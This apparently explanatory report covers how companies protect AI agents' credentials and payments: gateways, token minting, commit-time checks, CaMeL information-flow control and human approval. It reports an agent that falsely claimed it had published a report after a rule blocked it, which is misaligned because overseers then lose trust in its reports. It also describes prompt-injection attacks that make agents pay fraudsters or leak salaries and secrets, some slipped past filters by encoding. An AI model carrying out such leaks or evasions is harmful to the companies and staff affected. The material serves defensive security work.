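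With the owner's access, the attacker stole two engineers' tokens, switched off the protections on the release system and pointed it at malicious code. The attacker then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Normally the approval had to come from an account locked to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. The rule would have given little protection against this attacker anyway because, as Jensen and Wang point out, the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it.

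After March, LiteLLM adopted short-lived publishing tokens and began signing its Docker images. Neither helped in October, because the attacker controlled the pipeline that obtained the tokens and made the signatures. A customer who checked the signature on the malicious image would presumably have found it valid, because the image did come from LiteLLM's pipeline. Similarly, SPIRE correctly identifies an invoice agent even when the agent is about to pay a fraudster.

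### What it costs to keep the secrets in one place

Suppose a company has 30 agents with one service credential each, and each agent's machine has a probability *q* of leaking its credential in a given year. The company should expect to lose 30*q* credentials a year. If it moves all 30 credentials to a gateway with a yearly probability *g* of leaking them all, it should expect to lose 30*g*. The gateway loses fewer credentials on average if it is harder to break into than a typical agent's machine. That is a reasonable hope, since the gateway does not run a model that reads strangers' email. But a gateway leak exposes all 30 credentials at once, and the company has to replace them all on the same day.

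A company can reduce that worst case by running separate gateways for separate departments. Hartman's design also keeps credentials in a vault. The component that issues tokens fetches a credential only when needed and erases it from memory immediately after use. Malware running in that component could still copy each credential as it passed through, and Hartman concedes that the draft's main design can't reduce this exposure further.

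Secrets can also leave a gateway through its logs. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that some custom content checks caused the gateway to log request authorization headers, including API keys in plain text. Administrators could read them in the spending logs, and so could anyone with access to the company's monitoring data. A gateway that logs every request should remove credentials before it writes the entry.

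As a simple precaution against malicious releases, PyPI recommends configuring the installer to ignore versions less than, say, three days old. PyPI quarantined or froze all three malicious LiteLLM versions within about three hours, so this delay would have protected its users on both occasions. The October Docker images would have needed a separate, similar delay. However, the delay also holds back urgent security fixes, such as the ones for agentgateway, unless the company makes an exception for them.

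### Failing closed and failing open

A gateway that fails closed refuses requests when the checking service is down or cannot decide. One that fails open lets them through unchecked.

A gateway that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The invoice agent pays 40 invoices over an eight-hour day, so if all the downtime comes in a single outage during working hours, three or four invoices will come due during it, worth about €6,600 in total.

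| | Fails closed | Fails open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent working normally | Three or four payments wait until 10:43 | The agent pays them on time |
| Agent hijacked | No payments | Up to 10 × 43 × €5,000 = €2.15 million, to any account |

Failing open for 43 minutes therefore allows 86 times the gateway's daily cap of €25,000.

Suppose the delay costs the accounts department €50 in staff time. If a hijack would cost the full €2.15 million, failing open is worthwhile only when the chance that someone controls the agent during the outage is below 50 / 2,150,000, or one in 43,000. Most attackers would take less than the maximum, so this threshold is somewhat too strict. But an attacker may be able to cause the outage by overloading the gateway, which would make a hijack during an outage more likely than if the two were independent.

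The answer can differ for other agents. If an agent's job is to wake an engineer when a server fails, refusing its message could do far more harm than letting through a false alarm. The company can make this choice separately for each action.

If a company keeps the payment token only at the gateway and the whole gateway goes down, the payment API will reject every request because nothing else can add the token. Requests can go through unchecked (failing open) only if the gateway can still forward them when the policy service does not respond, or if the company keeps a spare token for emergencies. An agent that can reach the spare token can bypass the gateway at any time, not only during outages.

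A gateway also depends on other systems. If each payment needs the gateway, a policy service, a token store and a log, and each is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently, all four are working 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the time. If the gateway fails closed, payments stop for about 173 minutes a month, compared with 43 if they depended on only one of these systems.

Real failures also spread from one component to another. LiteLLM describes outages in April 2026 that began when a customer's database briefly stopped responding. The gateway froze while trying to reconnect, typically for 30 to 120 seconds, and the software managing it marked it as dead and killed it. In September, another customer's gateways ran out of memory when a model provider kept failing while a supporting data store was also unreachable. The gateway's records of failed attempts roughly doubled in size with every retry.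 Engineers had introduced the fault two weeks earlier in a change meant to hide credentials in those records.

A second copy of the gateway helps with ordinary breakdowns. If two copies fail independently, both are down for less than three seconds a month. But they usually run the same software, so a single fault can hit both, as the September fault hit the customer's whole fleet. The copies also have to share their records. *aiAuthZ* warns that without a shared store of used message numbers, one copy will accept a message that another has already accepted, while the company believes it has replay protection. The gateway also has to keep the daily total through a restart. If it comes back at 10:43 with the total at zero, the agent can spend another €25,000.

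Under Hartman's draft, the effect of an outage depends on which component fails. If the service that contacts human approvers is down, low-risk requests continue and the system refuses the rest. If SPIRE is down, agents that already have an identity can keep using it, but new agents cannot start. If the policy service, the token-issuing component, the vault or the log is unavailable, the system refuses all requests for credentials.

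Hartman also lists pressure to resume work as a serious threat, because staff may respond to an outage by creating an undocumented bypass. The draft therefore includes an official emergency procedure that skips the policy check but still writes to the log. Two people must authorize it, it expires after 30 minutes by default, and a review must follow. For the invoice agent, 30 minutes without the policy check would allow up to €1.5 million in payments. With only three or four invoices waiting, someone in accounts could pay them by hand more safely.

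## What harm can follow from requests the gateway allows?

The company's gateway can still allow requests that lead to harm, even if every request passes through it, it interprets each one as the payment API does, and it never goes down. The facts behind a decision can change before the payment goes out, calls that are harmless individually can cause harm together, and a request that satisfies every rule may still not be what the company wanted.

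### An approval withdrawn after the check

Suppose the payment API collects payments and sends them to the bank at noon. At 11:50 the gateway handles a €1,850 payment to Northgate Paper that needs the accounts manager's approval. The manager approved it that morning, so the gateway allows it. At 11:55 the manager learns that half the paper never arrived and withdraws the approval, but the API still sends the payment at noon.

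Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The gateway's decision was correct at 11:50, but nothing rechecked it at 12:00. If the API paid immediately, the gap would shrink to a fraction of a second but would not disappear.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which puts the deciding check at the moment a change becomes permanent. The service making the change must confirm, in the same indivisible step as the change, that a complete justification for it still holds. For the Northgate payment, there must be an approval for this exact payment that is still in force, and the facts it relied on must be the same now as when it was given. Any earlier step that the policy requires must also have finished, and the task must not have been cancelled.

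A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose the manager approves the payment while Northgate's supplier record is at version 7. Someone then changes the bank details, which creates version 8. A deputy approves the payment under version 8 and later withdraws that approval. A check that tests the conditions separately would pass, because the manager's approval is still live and the deputy's refers to the current record. Yet nobody who still approves the payment has approved it with the new bank details.

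Santos-Grueiro tested four defences on three small systems: a web page, a ticket service, and a group of agents working on separate branches of a task. Each system ran eight cases under each defence, for a total of 96 executions. The write was authorized in half of the cases.

| Defence | Authorized writes completed | Unauthorized writes let through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Recheck of the resource before the write | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
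| Full check inside the write | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Separate checker, then the full check inside the write | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The second defence rechecked what the agent was about to change, for example to confirm that a ticket was still at the expected version. This gives little evidence of whether anyone still approves the change. The defence allowed all three writes with forged evidence, two of the three with missing evidence, one of the three that had already lost authority, and all three that lost it just after the recheck.

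The separate checker, Santos-Grueiro's own CommitGate software, sits roughly where a gateway would. Adding it made the writes no safer than the full check inside the service did alone, although it could report which piece of evidence was missing. The cases were scripted and their expected outcomes fixed beforehand, so they show which kind of check can close the gap, but not how often the gap occurs in real systems.

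The full check is harder when one service holds the approvals and another makes the payments, because the payment API cannot stop the manager from withdrawing an approval in the other system. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, in which the approval service issues a single-use permit for the exact payment. The permit is valid for perhaps a few seconds, and the API uses it up as it pays. A withdrawal during those seconds has no effect, so the gap is as long as the reservation. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

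It also helps to tell the agent when something changes. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the prompt allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and the researcher altered one of these midway. When nobody told the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task with an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. But a notice can arrive too late. In a test with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, 28 writes lost their authority while waiting for a person's approval. Once the approval came, LangChain executed all 28 without giving the model a turn to reconsider.

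A company that rents its payment API cannot add a check inside the payment itself. It can still shorten the gap between the check and the payment, for instance by having the gateway hold the Northgate payment until 11:59 and check the approval then.

### Two single-use tokens for one payment

An agent can also make the same payment twice on one approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a user's confirmation for one transfer of $500. The agent gets a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost. The agent cannot tell whether the money moved, so it requests the transfer again. The issuer has a record that the first token was spent, but that does not stop it from creating a second token for the new request, and another $500 goes out.

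Allowed requests can cause harm without an attacker. Xu and colleagues gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each action uncertain in one of four ways. Over 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when the reply was lost and 24% after a hand-off to another agent or a restart.

Their system, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the authorized action instead of the token:

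1. The record identifies the user, the operation with all its arguments, the target, and the particular confirmation the user gave. A second request for the same thing returns the existing record.
2. Before the agent acts, CapLease marks the record as "prepared". If several requests arrive at once, only one can do this.
3. The call goes to the bank with a fixed key derived from the record. If the reply is lost, the retry carries the same key, and the bank returns the earlier result instead of paying again.
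4. When the bank's receipt arrives, CapLease marks the record as "committed".

CapLease prevented a second effect in all 4,036 cases where an agent repeated its proposal. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did just as well, so a company can get this benefit by keeping those records, without a new kind of token.

Step 3 depends on the bank's cooperation. If the bank ignores the key, CapLease can limit how many times it admits the action but cannot guarantee that the bank pays only once. The system also has to recognise that "€1,850" and "1850.00 EUR" are the same amount. In a test on pairs of equivalent calls, it missed 13.9%. Adding matching rules for each tool reduced this to 0.9%.

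Northgate may well send two genuine invoices for €1,850 in the same month. CapLease would allow the second payment after a new confirmation from the user. The invoice agent normally works without one, so the company would have to tell payments apart in some other way, such as by invoice number. (A fraudster can put a new number on an old invoice.)

### Continuous authorization

In the designs above, an approval stops working when someone withdraws it, uses it up, or changes a fact it named. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) proposes also reducing an agent's authority when the evidence that justified it no longer applies.

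Suppose the company tested the invoice agent on 500 old invoices before allowing it to pay up to €5,000 at a time, and then moved the agent to a newer model. The test results are still genuine, but they came from the previous model. Under Shajari's scheme, the agent's limit might fall to €500 until someone repeats the tests.

A counter called an authority epoch handles actions that have been authorized but not yet carried out. The counter goes up whenever the agent's authority changes, and each action carries the number that was current when the system authorized it. In Shajari's example, a trading order authorized under epoch 41 is waiting in a queue when new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and starts epoch 42. The enforcement point refuses the old order without anyone having edited a policy, and the order then needs a complete new authorization.

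In Shajari's prototype for a trading agent, the largest permitted order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent lost its permission to trade live when the simulated market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated. Its authority was restored when the market returned to those conditions. Changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect, as intended. In another test, two policies received identical evidence, but one allowed orders of $1,000 and no live trading while the other allowed $5,000 and live trading, so somebody still has to decide how much authority a given amount of evidence justifies.

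Evidence for the scheme is still limited. The tests cover one domain, and the prototype refused outdated orders at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker. This leaves open the gap between gateway and broker that commit-time authorization is meant to close. The scheme works only if some monitor detects the relevant change. Because one counter covers all of an agent's authority, reducing the agent's trading limit would also cancel queued actions unrelated to that limit.

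### What a monitor can enforce

Permissions that look harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the company lets the invoice agent read the mailbox and write to suppliers. The mailbox also contains a message with everyone's salaries. An injected instruction could make the agent read that message and email its contents to an attacker posing as a supplier, and the gateway would allow both calls.

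Muruaga's gateway can forbid such pairs within a session. The idea and the theory of its limits are much older. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) used a rule against sending messages after reading a file as its first example. A monitor needs very little memory to enforce that rule. It starts in a "no file read" state, in which the program may send messages. When the program first reads a file, the monitor moves to a "file read" state, in which the program may not send them.

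This kind of monitor watches one run of a program and can stop it, but has no information about what the program will do next or would have done under other circumstances. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. If a program violates a safety property, it does so at a particular step, and nothing it does later can repair the violation. Basin et al. (2012) note that access rules based on a program's history are safety properties.

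| Rule for the invoice agent | Can a monitor enforce exactly this rule? |
|---|---|
| Pay only listed accounts | Yes, the violation is a single request |
| Pay no more than €25,000 a day | Yes, if the monitor keeps a total |
| Send no email after reading the salary message | Yes, if the monitor remembers the reading |
| Pay every valid invoice eventually | No, an unpaid invoice might still be paid later |
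| Reveal nothing about salaries in any email | No, this depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different |

The fourth rule becomes a safety property if it has a deadline, such as 30 days. Even then, a gateway that can only allow or refuse requests cannot get an invoice paid on the thirtieth day, and can only report that the deadline has passed.

The last rule is about information flow. Suppose the agent writes to Northgate, "We will pay on Tuesday." The message reveals something about salaries if the agent would have written "Wednesday" had the payroll been larger, but not if it would have written "Tuesday" in any case. The text is identical in both cases, so watching one run cannot show whether the message reveals salary information.

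In practice, a monitor enforces a stricter rule that prevents the leak but also blocks some harmless behavior. The ban on all email after the agent reads the salary message is one such rule. Strict rules can block a lot of legitimate work, and the policy in the AgentDojo tests stopped more than half of it. The company can reduce this loss by tracking the salary data itself and blocking only messages that depend on it.

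### CaMeL and information-flow control

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers. Anything computed from the data inherits the label, and the system checks the labels before data leaves or affects an action.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, applies this to agents. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it splits the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, but it never reads the emails. A quarantined model reads the emails, but it has no tools. For the invoice agent, the plan might look like this:

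```
mail    = read_mail("new invoices")
invoice = quarantined_model("Find payee, account, amount", mail)
create_payment(invoice.payee, invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels. The privileged model finished the plan without reading the email, so a fraudulent email cannot add a step that forwards the company's mail. It can still change the value of invoice.account, so CaMeL checks a policy before each tool call. Because the account number is labeled as coming from an outside email, a policy can refuse the payment and require a number from the supplier records instead.

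The labels also help with the salary message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected prompt can make it send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check whether the text of the message came from private mail and whether the recipient may read it.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample payment rule that forbids both the recipient and the amount from depending on untrusted data. This rule would stop the invoice agent from paying anything, since the amount on an invoice always comes from the supplier's email. The company would have to take amounts from its own purchase orders, or accept untrusted amounts up to some limit.

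CaMeL's policies consider one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. Because it analyses the program instead of watching a run, it is not subject to Schneider's limit and can require that something eventually happens. One example rule requires an agent that opens a security ticket to close it later. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives the model an example of the violation, and the model tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe plans because it assumes that a loop might run any number of times.

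*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent test of CaMeL, ran five models on tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. Injected instructions succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it. In the remaining successes, text that one agent had treated as untrusted data reached another agent as part of its instructions. So a team of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone. The researchers' extension sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels attached. With it, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded.

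Most of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero does not show that GPT-5.5 is immune, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model have succeeded against every leading model in other tests. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

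However, putting CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate on a separate set of professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The extension lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point. These experiments ran without any policies on the data, so they measured only how well CaMeL protects the plan. A company that added a rule about account numbers would be better protected against the fraudulent invoice, but its agents would probably fail more tasks.

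Even a protected plan can give an outsider some influence. If the plan pays urgent invoices at once and queues the rest, a fraudster can write "urgent" on an invoice. This lets the fraudster choose between two steps that the plan already contains.

### A genuine invoice and a false account

Suppose a fraudster posing as Northgate phones the accounts department on Monday and persuades a clerk to change the bank details in the supplier record. On Friday, Northgate sends a genuine invoice for €1,850, and the agent looks up the account in the supplier record and pays the fraudster.

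All the controls would have worked as designed. The gateway found the account on the payee list, because the list comes from the supplier record. The amount was below every limit. The approval was current and covered this exact payment, and the agent paid only once. Under CaMeL, the account number would have carried a trusted label. A commit-time check could refuse a payment approved before Monday's change, but this one was approved afterwards.

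When such trusted records were accurate, Xu and colleagues' system allowed none of 9,584 unsafe test cases. When the researchers falsely marked outside information as coming from the user, it allowed 9,020, or 94%. A signature can prove that nobody has tampered with a record since it was signed, but not that the record was correct in the first place.

The company therefore needs to check the change of bank details as well as the payment. Someone could phone Northgate on a number the company had before Monday. The gateway could also hold the first payment to any new account, if the supplier system sends it the time of the last change to the details.

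### Human approval and approval fatigue

A person who has dealt with Northgate for years might stop Friday's payment, but only if the request includes a reason for suspicion, such as the fact that the account on file replaced the old one on Monday. Even a careful approver has no reason to refuse a request that reads only "Pay Northgate Paper €1,850 to the account on file?"

Many current prompts are closer to the first kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. A prompt might ask to run "python3 setup.py", for example, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In 80, users had switched the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

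The software may also do something other than what the person approved. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the approval did not cover what the product then executed. Cursor, for example, once showed users a command without its arguments. In the other five, the approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting the approved script. (Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so this is not a fair sample of agent products.)

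NIST warned about approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "allow" without reading. Under the €25,000 cap, 27 payments a day wait for approval, or 6,750 in a year of 250 working days. If one is fraudulent, the approver may have clicked "allow" several thousand times before it arrives. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product should not automate a decision just because the user has repeatedly approved it.

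According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative commercial agents offer is often another language model that reviews actions automatically and gives the user little or no control.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared both approaches with a third, in which users write standing rules. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and the third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

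The standing rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20.1 percentage points below individual approval and 14.5 points below the model. The rules themselves seldom let these actions through, because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, users had approved 133 when asked.

Fatigue alone does not explain this, because the group with standing rules received about 11 prompts each instead of 18, yet approved more of what it should have refused. Based on Yan's figures, about 60% of the excessive actions got through with standing rules, and about 40% still got through when people approved each action individually. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study cannot isolate the cause, but it does give reason not to assume that fewer prompts will make people more careful.

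Which actions need approval probably matters more than the number of prompts. One way to choose them is Muruaga's score, which selects the most dangerous actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar gate that also refuses forbidden actions and allows low-risk ones without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) considers this risk-based screening the only approach that promises both few interruptions and high security, but found no product that used it. It also warns that an "always allow" button silently widens what the agent can do.

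For the invoice agent, the company could require approval whenever a supplier's bank details have changed since the last payment. If the company has 200 suppliers and each changes banks once every five years, the approver would get about 40 requests a year, each with a specific reason to call the supplier.

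## How do the controls compare, and how can they be combined?

The company could check the invoice agent's payments in the agent's framework, at a gateway, at the payment API, or in all three. Each check costs money to build and run, and each can use different information about the payment.

### Six places for a check

Surapani and colleagues describe six places where a system can still stop a tool call. One of their examples is a calendar assistant whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. Suppose the model obeys and proposes the email:

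1. A guard beside the model receives the proposed call. It can refuse the outside address, but it has no record that the idea came from an invitation unless another component supplies one. A sub-agent that calls the email tool by another route avoids the guard.
2. A guard in the agent framework also has the user's request and the earlier steps. It can refuse the email because the user asked only for a summary and the instruction came from untrusted text. It covers only agents built on that framework.
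3. A wrapper around the email tool reads the recipient and can forbid outside addresses. It cannot distinguish this email from an outside email that the user wanted.
4. A gateway receives a valid token and an outside recipient. Without a record of who asked for what, it must either refuse all outside email or let this one through.
5. A sandbox can block the connection to the mail server or hide the salary files. If the agent may send email, the sandbox cannot determine whether a particular email fits the task.
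6. The mail service can refuse the email whatever route it took, but it often has only the identity of whoever holds the credential.

A check near the model therefore has more information about the task, while a check near the resource is harder to bypass. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system needs several layers. In the example, only the framework guard can refuse the email for the right reason, but only the mail service can reliably refuse an email that bypasses the framework.

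A company should not assume that its framework already contains such a guard. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited the default behavior of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe, and found that all of them leave authorization to the developer. In a mock payment system, an unauthorized payout went through without a guard, but a guard at the tool call blocked it.

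That guard also refused a payment whose amount was "NaN", the software value for "not a number". In most programming languages, NaN > 5000 is false, so a rule that refuses amounts above €5,000 would let the payment through. The invoice agent's policy has this weakness unless the gateway first checks that the amount is an ordinary number.

### Five failures compared

Identity checks and restricted tokens take effect before or alongside these six checks. The table compares them with the six, grouping the first three placements as checks in the agent framework. The entries are inferences from the tests and incidents, and they assume that each control works as designed.

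| Control | Stolen token | Hijacked agent | Over-wide scope | Avoided gateway | Harmful sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check at issuance | Helps only if the token is tied to the identity | No | No | No | No |
| Restricted token | Yes with a private key, otherwise limits the time and scope | Limits it to what the token permits | Yes, if the service enforces the restriction | The restrictions still apply | Only by leaving out one of the permissions |
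| Check in the agent framework | No, the thief does not use the framework | Refuses forbidden calls made through the framework | Yes, for the same calls | Can cover built-in tools that the gateway misses | Yes for known sequences, with a history |
| Gateway that holds the credentials | Leaves no service token with the agent to steal | Refuses forbidden requests | Yes, with a narrower policy | No | Yes for known sequences, if every step passes through it |
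| Sandbox | Can stop the agent from sending the token out | Limits its files and destinations | No | Yes, if the gateway is the only exit | Only by blocking a step entirely |
| Check at the receiving service | Its limits apply to the thief too | Its limits apply to the agent too | Yes, if the provider offers finer rules | Yes, every request arrives there | Only within that service |

The controls are weakest in the last column. A sequence such as reading the salary email and then posting its contents on a website involves two services, and each receives only its own request. A gateway or framework can forbid that pair of calls, but only if someone has thought of it beforehand. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms on whether they limit what an agent can learn or disclose by combining permitted calls. They rated information-flow control and provenance records, which track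 where data came from, as "partial" and gave the other eight no credit.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns against relying on the control in the first row alone, because an attacker can exploit a permission that was checked only at startup.

### Minting, proxying, or handing over the key

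Engineers disagree about whether an agent should hold a credential at all. Hartman's draft, Credential Broker for Agents, describes three ways for a broker to give an agent access to a service:

- Proxying: the broker forwards the agent's requests and uses credential injection.
- Minting: the broker uses the long-lived credential to obtain a narrow token that lasts seconds or minutes. The agent takes this token and calls the service directly.
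- Handing over: the agent gets the real long-lived key, and the broker schedules its revocation. If the revocation fails, the key keeps working indefinitely.

The draft recommends minting tokens as the main method and discourages handing over the key except for old services that support nothing better. A proxied call makes two network trips instead of one. The proxy is also a single point of failure, can become a bottleneck, and must handle every service's request format. With minting, the broker is needed only when the agent needs a new token. The large cloud providers already issue such tokens at very large scale.

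The draft makes its minted tokens sender-constrained, so a caller must prove it holds the matching private key to use one. It reserves proxying mainly for services that cannot verify that proof. For those services, the proxy verifies the proof before adding the real credential.

Posta calls this order of preference "backward" for most companies. He objects that too few services verify the proof and that the agent still holds a working secret until the token expires. Hartman's draft also lists the second problem as a weakness of minting.

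The two positions are closer than they sound. If Posta is right that few services verify the proof, most traffic would go through the proxy, which is the draft's fallback. But the draft is ambiguous about services that can issue short-lived tokens but cannot verify the proof. It recommends minting wherever a service can issue such tokens, and lists GitHub as an example, but it also recommends the proxy for services that cannot verify the proof. The draft's smallest version omits the private key, so its agents would hold short-lived bearer tokens. Hartman submitted the draft as an individual, and it was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

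### When the hijacked agent is the threat

Minting with a private key works nearly as well as proxying against a thief who copies the token. It works less well against a hijacked agent, because the agent holds both the token and the private key.

Suppose the broker gives the invoice agent a 60-second token, the lifetime in one of the draft's examples. The broker can compare the service, action and resource named in the token request with policy and with the agent's past behavior. But it does not receive the payment requests, so once the agent has the token, it can make ten payments of €5,000 to the fraudster, and only the payment API can stop them. If the broker keeps issuing tokens, the maximum loss is again €3 million an hour.

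A proxy receives every payment and can check the account against the payee list. This is a strong reason to prefer proxying for the invoice agent, unless the payment API accepts tokens that name one payee and one amount.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives another reason not to rely on narrower tokens. In an early version of its hosted agent service, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an injected prompt only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic objects that narrowing the tokens, the obvious fix, "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and that assumption weakens as models improve. It moved the tokens for MCP tools to a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy now fetches them and makes the calls.

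The argument is sound for tokens whose limits are hard to reason about, such as write access to a code repository. It matters less for a token that can only pay Northgate €1,850. A proxy's policy also depends on the same kind of assumptions, about what an agent can do with the requests the proxy permits.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company that had found credentials scattered across shell settings and configuration files. The company moved them all to a proxy beside each agent, so an attacker who takes over an agent gets access to the proxy but not the keys. The proxy's policy only limits the rate, destination and size of requests, so a fraudulent payment of €4,900 would pass, since it is one small request to an approved service.

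### Approved destinations and unapproved contents

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a proxy that checks the destination of outgoing data but not its contents. The coding agent was given small tasks in a code repository, some of which required it to upload a status report to an approved service. In the attack tasks, a file or tool result contained instructions to do something harmful, such as adding a secret to the upload. The researchers examined the saved files and the data that arrived rather than relying on the controls' own logs.

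The larger of their two main experiments had 300 runs:

| Setup | Attack runs that did harm, of 36 | Harmless tasks completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 | 24 |
| Rules on proposed tool calls | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox without network access | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with a proxy for approved requests | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a search for lines from secret files | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox prevented all the observed harm, but it also stopped every harmless task that needed the network. Adding the proxy let those tasks run again, but also let secrets out, because they went to the approved service. The sandbox and proxy together therefore allowed more harm than the sandbox alone. The search for secret lines missed two attacks in which the agent sent the secret value without the label in front of it. In a separate experiment, encoding the secret also got it past the search.

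Singh and Srinivasa then allowed only a fixed public message, in a few exact forms. This blocked both attack runs, but also both harmless uploads, because the agent had typed a backslash and the letter n where the rule expected a line break. A version that accepted either form let the harmless uploads through and still blocked the attacks. These follow-ups had only two runs of each task, and all the experiments used a single model, so the exact rates mean little. The main result does not depend on sample size, because a proxy that does not check the contents of a request cannot stop a secret inside it.

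After each of the four refusals by the exact rule, the agent also claimed that it had published its report. A company should therefore confirm payments using the payment API's records, not the agent's summary.

### Two vendors' objections to gateways

Okta sells identity software, including a product for AI agents. Okta's *What is the AI last-mile problem?* objects that a gateway can hide the user's identity from the receiving service. In its example, an internal bot looks up salaries for an employee, who may read only his own, and for the chief financial officer, who may read and change everyone's. If the bot reaches the salary system with one shared key, the system cannot tell the two users apart and will give the employee a colleague's salary if he asks for it. Okta proposes a short-lived token that carries only the permissions that the agent and the user have in common, so that the salary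 system would refuse this request.

This is a real problem with shared keys, but Okta overstates it when it writes that a gateway can by design check only what the agent may do. Posta's gateway keeps a separate token for each user, so GitHub receives Charlie's token when Charlie asks. Posta objects that the method behind Okta's token works only if both the company's login system and the receiving service support it, and few services do yet. A company would also have to store the resulting token, so it would still need a vault.

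Okta's token would not stop a hijacked agent either. If the chief financial officer asks the agent to summarise a document that contains malicious instructions, the token permits the agent to change everyone's salary. Okta advises companies to keep their gateways for routing, rate limits and cost control.

Obsidian Security sells a product that blocks agents' actions by connecting to the control interfaces of AI platforms, which report an agent's actions and sometimes let outside software refuse them. The product does not need a gateway in the path of the agents' traffic. Obsidian Security's *Runtime Enforcement Without a Gateway* (2026) argues that an inline gateway delays every call, can stop all of a company's agents when it fails, and collects sensitive data in one place.

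In Obsidian's best example, a Salesforce administrator builds an agent that runs on the administrator's credentials. A colleague without Salesforce access asks the agent for customer records. The token is valid and the request looks ordinary, so a gateway that checks only the token and the request would allow it. Obsidian's software also compares the colleague's own access with the agent's, and blocks the request.

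A gateway that identifies the user could make the same comparison, so the example mostly supports checking the user, wherever the check happens. The complaint about delay is fair, but the delay is small. Obsidian imagines ten tool calls adding a full second, while the Open Agent Passport's median of 53 milliseconds per call would add about half a second, excluding network time. Obsidian also says that the AI platform keeps running if Obsidian's product fails, which seems to mean that the product fails open and actions go ahead unchecked.

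In August 2026, Obsidian could block agents' actions only on Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft Copilot. On the other platforms it lists, it could map and report what agents can access but could not block their actions. The company says its product does not prevent prompt injection itself and that customers still need gateways to control data leaving their networks.

Obsidian's approach may be the only one available for agents that run on someone else's platform, where a company cannot install its own gateway. The invoice agent runs on a server the company rents, so a gateway suits it better.

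### A read-only research agent

Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the control to the risk. An agent can carry a narrow token for low-risk reads, a server should check medium-risk operations, and a person should approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The controls for the three agents below are based on this rule, with some exceptions.

Suppose a research agent compares the company's supply contracts with prices on the public web. It only reads, so it can't spend money or delete anything. But the address of a web page it requests can contain data. A malicious page could contain an instruction to add Northgate's contract price to the agent's next search, and a read-only token would not stop the agent from sending it.

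A reasonable combination has three parts:

- The agent runs in a sandbox and does its web research first. The sandbox then closes web access for the rest of the session.
- Only after that does a broker mint a five-minute, read-only token for the contract library, limited to what the user may read.
- The agent reaches its model through a proxy that holds the model key.

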